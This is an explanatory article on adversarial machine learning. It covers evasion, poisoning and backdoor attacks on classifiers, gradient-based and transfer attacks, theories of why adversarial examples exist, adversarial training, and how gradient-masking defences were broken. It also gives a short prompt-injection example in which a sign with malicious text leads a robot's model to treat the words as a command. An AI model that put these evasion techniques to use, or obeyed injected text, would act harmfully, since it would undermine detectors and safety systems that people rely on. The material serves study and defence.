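# Whether hacking and malware can defeat AI systems that recognise threats correctly

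## What correct recognition means, and where an attacker can intervene

A recognition system is a computer program that assigns inputs to classes. It might classify a medical scan as showing a tumour or healthy tissue, a photographed road sign as a stop sign or a speed limit, or a file as malicious or harmless. Most such systems now use machine learning, in which the program learns from a large set of examples how to tell the classes apart. This training produces a model, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many stored numbers called weights. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on such models and defences against them. Some recognition systems look for malware, which is software written to do harm, and attackers also use malware to break into the computers that run recognition systems.

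Hacking or malware can defeat a system that recognises threats correctly. Developers measure accuracy on inputs that nobody chose in order to cause errors, so a high score doesn't measure how the system handles inputs that somebody did choose for that purpose. How hard the attack is depends on what the attacker can reach, and a stranger with a printed sticker can reach much less than an intruder who controls the machine.

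### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each input within a stated limit. The two can differ widely, as in this invented example of an image classifier tested on 1,000 images.

| Test (invented figures) | Correct labels out of 1,000 | Accuracy |
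|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 960 | 96% (clean) |
| The same images after an attacker has altered each within the limit | 70 | 7% (robust) |

A model $h$ assigns a class $h(x)$ to an input $x$ whose true class is $y$. Clean accuracy estimates the probability that $h(x) = y$ when the pair $(x, y)$ comes from the same source as the training examples. Robust accuracy counts an input as correct only if $h(x') = y$ for every $x'$ in $S(x)$, the set of all versions of $x$ that the attacker may produce, including $x$ itself. Because $S(x)$ includes $x$, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and it may be far lower because a single misclassified version makes the input count as wrong.

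The gap follows from what training optimises. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that almost all learning algorithms assume that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. An attacker deliberately breaks that assumption. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) explains that the theoretical guarantees behind supervised learning concern only the expected loss, an average over inputs weighted by how often they occur. Errors on inputs that almost never occur add almost nothing to that average. In the extreme case, a model could score 100% and still be wrong about many inputs of probability zero. Ordinary use would never expose those errors, but an attacker can search for them.

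Even models trained specifically to resist attack are less accurate when attacked. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 such models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The most robust model reached 93.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures (clean accuracy) and 75.28% under attack (robust accuracy). The averages over all 98 were 87.49% and 53.44%.

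Even these robust figures are best read as upper limits. Nobody can try every version in $S(x)$, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs the model still recognises correctly. A better attack may lower that count. *RobustBench* (2020), the public leaderboard from which Bunzel took the models, was set up because such tests are error-prone and tend to overestimate robustness. It runs the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, against every model and invites adaptive attacks, which are designed to overcome a particular defence using knowledge of how it works.

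### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A robust accuracy figure is meaningful only with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The CIFAR-10 figures above hold for small changes spread over the whole picture, so they give no assurance against an attacker who covers one corner with a sticker.

What the attacker knows varies most from case to case. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, adds a grey-box range in between, where the attacker may, for instance, know a model's design but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box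 attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

That ranking is reasonable, but secrecy gives less protection than it might seem to. Companies often ship compressed copies of their models to customers' phones, and Papernot and colleagues note that an attacker may recover the internals by reverse engineering such a copy. Attacks also transfer between models, so one built against a substitute that the attacker trained often works on the target too.

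The attacker's abilities can be just as specific. An attacker may be able to add examples to the training data but not choose their labels, or query a model but not access the computer that runs it. Each ability exposes a different part of the system to attack.

### From the scene to the decision

Papernot and colleagues describe a machine learning system as a pipeline. In a car, a camera records a road scene, software turns the recording into pixels, a model labels the pixels "stop sign", and the car brakes. A network monitor similarly records traffic, extracts features, labels the traffic as an attack and blocks the sender. The pipeline can be divided further into the scene or file, sensor, stored data, model weights, output and decision, and an attacker can intervene at each stage.

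At the start of the chain, the attacker changes the object that the system has to recognise, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. Attackers have much more control in malware detection, because the malware author writes the entire file that the detector examines. Both kinds of attacker face limits, since a marking on a sign has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, and a disguised malicious program still has to run and do what it was written to do.

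The next point where an attacker can intervene is the sensor. The attacker leaves the scene unchanged and interferes with the light, sound or other signal that reaches the sensor. The model may then label its input correctly even though that input no longer matches the world.

Once the signal is stored as data, an attacker with access to the file can alter individual pixels or bytes before the model receives them. Much of the academic literature studies this situation, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) questions whether it is realistic, because an adversary that deep in the system could just as well change the prediction directly. This objection is strong for a camera wired to a computer inside a car, but weaker for an upload service or a malware scanner, where outsiders routinely submit files and can choose every byte without breaking in. Training data are also stored,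 so an attacker who can alter them before the model learns from them can influence the next link, the weights, without access to the finished model.

An attacker may also change the weights directly by tampering with the training software, supplying a doctored model to an organisation that downloads models from others, or overwriting the file that stores the weights. The model outputs a label, usually with a confidence score, and an intruder on the host computer can replace either one. At the final stage, the decision, an attacker leaves recognition alone and alters the rule or command that follows from it, such as the confidence level at which an alarm sounds or the order to the brakes.

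An attack can pass through several links, and the harm often appears far from where the attacker got in. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar machines controlled by large AI models, therefore classifies an attack by the first trust boundary the attacker breaks. In its example, someone leaves a sign with malicious text in a robot's surroundings. The camera and the text reader work correctly, but the model then treats the words as a command. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text so that a language model reading it takes it for an instruction. The robot may then make a dangerous movement even though nobody has touched its motors, and a better text reader would not help because the robot already reads the sign accurately.

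### The classes of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker causes an error while the system is in use by changing the input, without changing the model. The altered input is an adversarial example if its true class stays the same. For example, a stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign, and disguised malware that still steals passwords is still malware.

Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from so that the model later makes errors. It can make the model worse at everything or only on a few inputs that the attacker cares about. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, so that the model performs as usual and its users suspect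 nothing. A backdoored model can therefore pass an accuracy test on clean data.

System compromise is the older and more familiar kind of attack, in which an intruder gains unauthorised control over the computer, network or software around the model, usually through malware. The owner loses integrity, the assurance that nobody without authorisation has altered the data, weights or outputs. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the host platform out of their taxonomy because they treat them as a matter for conventional cybersecurity. That division is sensible for specialists, but the owner of a system has to worry about attacks on both the host and the model. *A Marauder's Map* stresses that the two depend on each other, since a weakness in either can expose the other. For example, an attacker who has learned to evade a malware detector can get malware onto the computer it guards.

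### Missed threats, false alarms and unusable systems

An attacker trying to evade a recognition system wants it to miss a threat, so that a malicious file passes, a tumour goes unreported or a car drives through a junction where it should stop. Attackers can sometimes achieve this without causing a wrong label. Papernot and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector that raises an alarm only above a certain level of confidence, so an attacker only has to push the confidence below that level.

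A false alarm is the opposite error, a harmless input that the system labels as a threat. Security specialists count both errors as violations of integrity, since in both the attacker dictates the output. But their consequences differ, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show the difference when real threats are rare. Suppose a hypothetical company scans 100,000 files a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that labels every file harmless would be 99.9% accurate and catch nothing. A detector that catches all 100 and wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand would also be 99.9% accurate, and would give analysts about one false alert for each real one. If an attacker can raise the second detector's rate of false alerts to 2%, its accuracy falls only to 98%, but the analysts face about 2,000 false alerts a day, roughly twenty for every real one, and may well stop reading them.

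An attacker can also defeat a detector by making it unusable, which specialists call a loss of availability. The attacker can trigger false alarms, corrupt the training data until the model is unreliable, or submit inputs designed to consume as much computing time and energy as possible. In machines that act on their own, one wrong output at the wrong moment may be enough. Papernot and colleagues describe images that force a self-driving car to stop immediately and so block a motorway. For the same reason, halting whenever the input looks suspicious is only a partial defence. It makes a system harder to trick into a dangerous act, but it also gives attackers an easier way to shut the system down from outside.

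### Where the question arises, and its early history

Malware detection always involves an adversary, since somebody wrote every malicious file and most of those people want it to evade detection. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of research by Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), includes self-driving vehicles, medical AI and finance among its case studies. Whether an attacker can defeat recognition matters most for weapons that use it to select targets, and their opponents have every reason to look for a way to do it.

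Attackers outside the laboratory do try to fool AI recognition systems, mostly by simple means. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, which verifies identities by face recognition for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. The figure does not show how many succeeded. They also describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 pages the detector was uncertain about, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

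The field began before 2014, contrary to what Tekeste and colleagues complain is a widespread belief. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, which they list under evasion, although Papernot and colleagues describe Kearns's analysis as one of corrupted training samples, which is poisoning. The first practical target was the spam filter. At a conference at MIT in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that only 0.04% of messages padded with random words got through. But a spammer who could see which messages arrived could learn, after 10,000 attempts, a small set of words that worked. In the same year Dalvi and colleagues showed that slight changes to a message could get it past linear classifiers, which add up a weighted score for each word, and in 2005 Lowd and Meek presented the related "good word" attack. Barreno and colleagues then sorted attacks on learning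 systems into evasion, poisoning and other classes. Some researchers hoped that more complex models would resist attacks better. In 2013 Biggio's group and Szegedy's group independently found an efficient way to compute harmful changes from the model's own mathematics, and Szegedy's group showed that changes too small for a person to notice could mislead the best image-recognition networks of the time.

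## Why small changes to an input can fool an accurate classifier

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point. A classifier combines thousands of these numbers to reach its decision. If an attacker changes each number slightly, and every change pushes the classifier's score the same way, the small effects can add up to reverse the decision even though nobody can see the changes.

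### The arithmetic of a linear score

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the products to get a score $w \cdot x$, and answers "threat" if the score is positive and "harmless" if it is negative. Suppose an attacker may move each value up or down by at most $\varepsilon$. Adding a change $\eta$ to the input gives

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta .$$

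The change to one value, $\eta_i$, can lower the score by at most $\varepsilon |w_i|$. It does so when the attacker lowers the values that have positive weights and raises those that have negative ones, each by the full $\varepsilon$. The largest total change is therefore

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| .$$

Suppose an input has 10,000 values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by $\varepsilon = 0.03$, about 8 steps on the usual colour scale of 255, shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003. If all 10,000 values change by this amount, each in the direction that moves the score the same way, the score shifts by 3.0.

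If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift in the score (the standard deviation) is $\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, or 0.03. Random noise therefore moves a score of 2 to around 1.97 or 2.03, and the classifier still labels the input a threat. An attacker who chooses the directions can change the same values by the same amounts and lower the score to −1.

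If the weights are all equal in size, the chosen change is $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective as the random one, where $n$ is the number of input values. That factor is 100 here and would be 1,000 for an input of a million values. To overcome the margin of 2, the attacker needs an $\varepsilon$ just above 0.02. Random signs would need an $\varepsilon$ of 2, twice the distance from black to white, to produce a typical shift that large.

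Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy set out this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits. It rose to 99% when they made each pixel lighter or darker by a quarter of the brightness range, whichever made a mistake more likely. This is a large change, but people could still read the digits easily because they are almost purely black and white.

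### Gradient attacks

A neural network is not a single weighted sum, so there is no fixed list of weights from which to read off the worst direction. An attacker who has the network can calculate one for each input, using the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$. The loss measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on input $x$ when the true class is $y$. Training lowers the loss by adjusting $\theta$. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and raises the loss by adjusting $x$:

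$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big) .$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value increases. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each rate, and each input value then moves in that direction by $\varepsilon$, the full permitted amount. The calculation takes about as much computation as one training step. For a linear classifier, it gives exactly the worst change derived above.

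This method of altering inputs is only approximate for a neural network, yet Goodfellow and colleagues found that it worked on a wide variety of models. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. A system that sends only doubtful cases to a human would not have sent most of these errors for review.

The slopes change as the input moves, so a stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

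$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big) .$$

Here $x^t$ is the input after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $S(x)$ is, as before, the set of versions the attacker may produce. The projection $\Pi_{S(x)}$ replaces any result outside that set with the nearest permitted one. If each value may change by at most $\varepsilon$, this means clipping each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The method is called projected gradient descent, although the attacker uses it to increase the loss.

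Such a climb is not guaranteed to reach the highest point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The climbs ended at many points that were far apart but had almost the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist.

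An ordinary network has little defence against this attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ran it against a standard network for CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy under attack was 3.7% when they allowed shifts of 3 steps in 255, and 0.7% when they allowed 8 steps.

### Attacks without the weights

Both formulas need the gradient, and calculating it requires the weights. An attacker who lacks the weights can train a substitute on similar data, compute examples against it, and use them on the target. Such examples can transfer well. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. The combination had an error rate of 91.1% on examples computed against all twelve networks together, and 87.9% on examples computed against just one of them.

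Those twelve networks shared a design and a training set, which a real attacker may have to guess, so transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box ones. Mądry and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 network against attack, and it labelled 64% of pictures correctly under transfer attacks and 46% when the attacker had its weights.

An attacker can instead query the target. If the system returns a score, the attacker can change one input value slightly and estimate the slope for that value from how much the score moves. In the linear example, 10,001 queries (one for the original and one for each value) would reveal all 10,000 weights. A network's slopes hold only near the current input, so the attacker has to repeat the process, although changing many values at once reduces the number of queries. A system that returns only a label reveals less per query, but the attacker can still find a point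 where the label changes and search along that boundary for a version closer to the original. The spam-filter attack of 2004 relied on such yes-or-no answers.

An operator can slow this second method by limiting the number of queries or hiding the scores. Neither measure helps much against transfer, because the attacker does all the searching on the substitute and may need to submit only one file.

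### Local linearity

Researchers first guessed that accurate networks have these damaging directions because of extreme non-linearity and overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the cause is linearity. Designers build networks from almost linear parts because such networks are easier to train, and on this view the networks inherit the weakness of the linear score.

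They had other evidence besides the success of the one-step attack. When they gradually increased $\varepsilon$ along the attack direction for a picture of a 4, the network's class scores changed in nearly straight lines. The wrong answers persisted over a wide range of $\varepsilon$, so they were not confined to small, isolated pockets. They also tried a much less linear model, which responds strongly only near a stored pattern. It still misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

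A direct test has since contradicted the strict version of the explanation, in which linearity is the whole cause. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of inputs divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. If the strict version were right, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different ones, and that the attack direction passes through more non-linearity than a random direction does. Mądry and colleagues had already found successful changes that point partly against the gradient at the starting picture, so the loss falls before it rises, which cannot happen with a linear function.

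A looser version of the linear explanation is still consistent with these results. Thousands of small changes to an input can add up only if the slopes stay roughly aligned along the way, but the slopes don't have to be constant. This explains the size of the effect, but not what the network is responding to when the label changes.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the network is responding to real information. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

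$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0 .$$

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0 .$$

Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use both robust features and features that small changes to the input can disrupt. In a picture of a cat, the presence of ears may be a robust feature. A faint texture that happens to accompany cats may be just as useful for prediction, but an attacker can erase or reverse it with changes nobody would notice.

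Their main experiment tests whether the changes in adversarial examples carry such information:

1. They took each training picture, for instance a dog, and chose a different target class, for instance "cat".
2. They altered the picture slightly until a standard network labelled it "cat". To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They stored the altered picture with the label "cat". After they had done this for the whole training set, nearly every label looked wrong to a human.
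4. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their true labels.

If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned nothing useful about real cats. The researchers ran the experiment once with random target classes and once with a fixed rule that relabelled each class as the next one on the list.

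| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class relabelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Gabriel Goh showed that some of the visible content can leak into the random-target version, which may account for a small part of its accuracy. The fixed rule avoids this problem because the visible content predicts the wrong class, so a network that had learned from that content would score below guessing. The results are strong evidence that adversarial changes can carry patterns that genuinely predict the class.

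The result also suggests why an attack built for one network can fool another. Two networks trained on similar data will probably pick up the same faint patterns, so a change that reverses a pattern for one also reverses it for the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

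But shared patterns don't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about real pictures. Crawford and colleagues, who reproduced the relabelling result, measured how common such examples are. They retrained the attacked network four times from different random starts and tested each successful adversarial example on the copies. They counted an example as a "bug" of the original network if it hardly affected the copies. Bugs made up 39.6% of successful examples at a limit of 3 steps in 255, 14.5% at 5 steps and only 0.2% at 8.

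Very small changes therefore often exploit quirks of a single network, while changes at the limit most researchers use nearly always exploit patterns that other networks share. The exact proportions depend on the threshold for "hardly reacted". In a separate check that supports this distinction, Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts to adversarial pictures. Ordinary adversarial pictures kept their false label 95.1% of the time, whereas 85.7% of a set built not to transfer to other networks went back to the true label.

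A further experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that a hardened network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a partly robust model, but when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the robustness nearly vanished under a stronger attack. Robust accuracy at 8 steps in 255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network hardened directly. The new network had apparently still found fragile patterns in the filtered pictures, so filtering the data once is not enough to remove them.

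### High-dimensional geometry

A third group of explanations starts from the number of values in the input. Each value can be treated as one dimension of a space, and each possible picture as a point in it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Distances and volumes in such a space behave very differently from those in three dimensions.

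Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They collected samples by repeatedly starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network reached that confidence, then estimated the number of independent directions in which the samples varied. For a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Real photographs of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. Nearly all the samples looked like noise to a person, although the network classified them with high confidence as cats or trucks.

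A region that extends in almost every direction comes close to almost every point. A photograph of a dog is therefore right beside both the "cat" region and the "truck" region. The same was true of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, without a fixed list of classes. Its region for a string of gibberish was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

Some earlier geometric arguments derive the weakness of every possible classifier from the shape of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had objected that the earlier geometric arguments cannot be the full explanation, because researchers have trained fairly robust models on the same pictures. The newer account meets this objection better, since it concerns the regions a particular network has learned. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, though even the most robust had about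 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, and hardening a network might change both its robust accuracy and the dimension of its regions without one causing the other.

The explanations are compatible, and each explains something the others don't. Summed slopes explain how tiny changes reach a large total, shared patterns explain why the same change fools different networks, and geometry explains why a wrong class is always nearby. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also reports that researchers recognise no single cause. It adds another possible cause, which is that networks represent features along overlapping directions, so a change aimed at one feature also disturbs others.

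### Stable under noise, unstable under attack

Geometry also explains how the same accurate model can withstand heavy noise but fail under a small, deliberately chosen change. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues proved this for a very simple case in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023). Two classes of points each fill a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and the balls' centres are $2c$ apart. The classifier labels each point by which side of the plane midway between the centres it lies on.

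With a small $c$ the balls overlap heavily, and in two or three dimensions the classifier would often be wrong. In many dimensions, however, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the plane that cuts through its centre. Nearly every point is therefore on the correct side of the boundary and only about $c$ away from it. If the points fill the balls evenly, the probabilities satisfy

$$P(\text{correct label}) \ge 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - c^2)^{n/2},$$

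$$P(\text{some change of length at most } \delta \text{ causes an error}) \ge 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1 - (\delta - c)^2\big)^{n/2},$$

$$P(\text{a random change of length at most } \delta \text{ causes an error}) \le \Big(1 - \big(\tfrac{c}{1 + \delta}\big)^2\Big)^{n/2}.$$

The second bound holds for $\delta$ between $c$ and $1 + c$. With $n$ = 3,072, as for CIFAR-10, $c$ = 0.1 and $\delta$ = 0.2, the classifier mislabels at most about one point in ten million, yet an attacker can fool it on all but about one point in ten million. A random change of the same length as the attacker's causes an error at most about once in 44,000 tries, and a random change five times as long causes one at most about 2% of the time.

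Real networks show the same pattern. In the published version of their paper, Sutton and colleagues (2024) found the smallest successful attack their method could produce for each picture. They then tried 2,000 random changes, each up to a set multiple of that attack's size, and counted the picture as failing if any of them altered its label. The CIFAR-10 and road-sign figures are medians over tests in which a network had to separate two classes.

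| Test pictures | Clean accuracy | Pictures an attack could fool | Of those, failing under noise up to 2× the attack's length | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| German road signs | 98.51% | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes (ResNet-50) | 70.8% | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |

The column for tenfold noise shows that stability under noise has limits, at least for small pictures. Even tenfold noise seldom caused an error on the ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 values each, as the theory predicts for higher dimensions. These comparisons set the total length of the change. Noise that moves every value by a fixed amount grows longer as the number of values rises, so a tester has to say whether the limit applies to the total length or to each value before comparing noise with an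 attack.

The margin is the distance between typical inputs and the decision boundary. A large margin makes a classifier dependable in daily use, but it also makes the classifier's adversarial errors almost impossible to find by chance. Sutton and colleagues also analysed a case in which the margin shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. Random noise then caused errors at a steady rate, so an ordinary test would have found them.

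### What this means for testing

Random trials do not reveal the weakness. In the linear example with a score of 2, the chance that random signs reverse the decision is below one in $10^{900}$, by a standard bound on sums of coin tosses (Hoeffding's inequality). Testers could never run enough trials to see a reversal, but an attacker who has the weights can find one with a single calculation. Sutton and colleagues likewise conclude that the number of random samples needed to expose a vulnerable input grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

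Testing a system on road signs photographed in rain, fog and poor light, or on a million scans with added sensor noise, shows how well it copes with those conditions. A system could pass these tests perfectly and still have a robust accuracy of zero. To learn how it copes with attacks, a tester has to search for errors as an attacker would, by running gradient attacks repeatedly from different starting points and, where those fail, trying transfer and query attacks as well. A gradient attack can fail because the gradient is uninformative at that point, even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

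Adding random noise to the training data works no better. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack, and the attack still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% without the noise. Sutton and colleagues also found little benefit, and a large loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training, which uses the most damaging altered examples the developer can find, helps far more.

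## Training a classifier to resist altered inputs, and what it costs

Adversarial training makes a classifier more resistant to altered inputs by training it on them. At every step, the developer alters the training pictures so that the current network mislabels them, then adjusts the network to label them correctly. The method has lasted longer than most other early defences. But a network trained this way usually makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and training it takes several times as much computation.

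### Attack and defence in one formula

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the training examples. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. If the developer could bring the whole expression close to zero, almost no permitted change would fool the network. Mądry and colleagues couldn't solve either half exactly, so they approximated the inner half with projected gradient descent. For CIFAR-10, one training step went like this:

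1. They took a small batch of training pictures with their true labels.
2. They moved each picture to a random point within the limit of 8 steps in 255 for each colour value.
3. They attacked the current network with seven gradient steps of size 2, which raised the loss while keeping each picture within the limit.
4. They calculated the loss on the altered pictures, still using the true labels, and adjusted the weights to lower it.

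The attack has to start again at every step because the weights have changed. The weight adjustment treats the altered pictures as fixed, although different weights would have led to different attacks. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Real networks meet neither condition, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training. Because the attack may miss the worst version of a picture, the method gives no certificate (a proof that no permitted change can succeed).

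Most of the extra computation in training goes to the attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

When Mądry and colleagues trained against the one-step attack with a large limit, which needs less computation, the network learned to handle the narrow set of changes that attack produces but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Small networks also failed, because a boundary that keeps every permitted version of a picture on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the pictures themselves. The smallest networks ended up assigning every input to the same class. The large CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy against an attacker who had its weights was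 87.3% accurate on unaltered pictures, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences of the same period seemed to work better, with smaller drawbacks. Most of them left the network's errors in place but made them harder to find, because the attacker no longer had a useful gradient.

Defensive distillation trains a network on the smoothed confidence scores of an earlier one. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) reports that it cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5% and shrank the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$. Carlini and Wagner later defeated the defence with a different optimisation method, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026).

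In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, and seven relied on hidden gradients.

Some of the seven passed the picture through a filter that has no usable slope. Rounding each colour value to a coarse scale is a simple example, because the output stays flat between jumps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But such a filter $g$ barely changes the picture, so $g(x) \approx x$. An attacker can run the real filter forwards and ignore it when calculating the gradient:

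$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z = g(x)} .$$

Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little and the attack still finds an adversarial example.

Other defences changed the picture at random before classifying it, so a gradient calculated for one random change was wrong for the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random changes. Some defences instead cleaned up the picture in a long loop, which acts like an extremely deep network and makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can avoid calculating a gradient through it by searching only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged.

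These attacks, which stayed within the limits the designers had set, reduced the accuracy of four of the seven defences to 0%, and of the other three to 5%, 9% and 55%. The network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened was still 47% accurate.

Testers can often spot hidden gradients from inconsistent results. An attacker who has the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, and many small steps should work at least as well as one large step. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should always succeed. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could shift each pixel by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture the same uniform grey, so that figure showed only that the attack had failed.

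### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

The designers of the failed defences had tested them, but usually not against fully adaptive attacks, such as the one that bypasses a filter. Athalye and colleagues point out that attackers have the easier task, because one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of security, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

Adaptive attacks take skilled work for each new defence, which makes results hard to compare. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein offered a compromise, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary, and the fourth uses only the network's scores, so hidden gradients don't affect it. A picture counts as correctly recognised only if all four attacks fail to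 make the network misclassify it. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and, by Talluri's account, in all but one case found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

The *RobustBench* leaderboard adopted AutoAttack and added admission rules aimed at the three ways of hiding gradients. A model must have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and contain no optimisation loop, although defences with a provable guarantee can be exempt. *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a 2020 version of the leaderboard, lists four published defences with clean accuracy between 89% and 94% and robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%. Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, less than two points below the figure they had reported.

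AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so designers can fit a defence to it, knowingly or not. Talluri reports that a newer attack by Guo and colleagues beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Another defence, diffusion purification, uses an image generator to redraw each picture before it reaches the classifier. Talluri reports that its apparent robustness collapsed once Kassis and colleagues calculated the gradients correctly.

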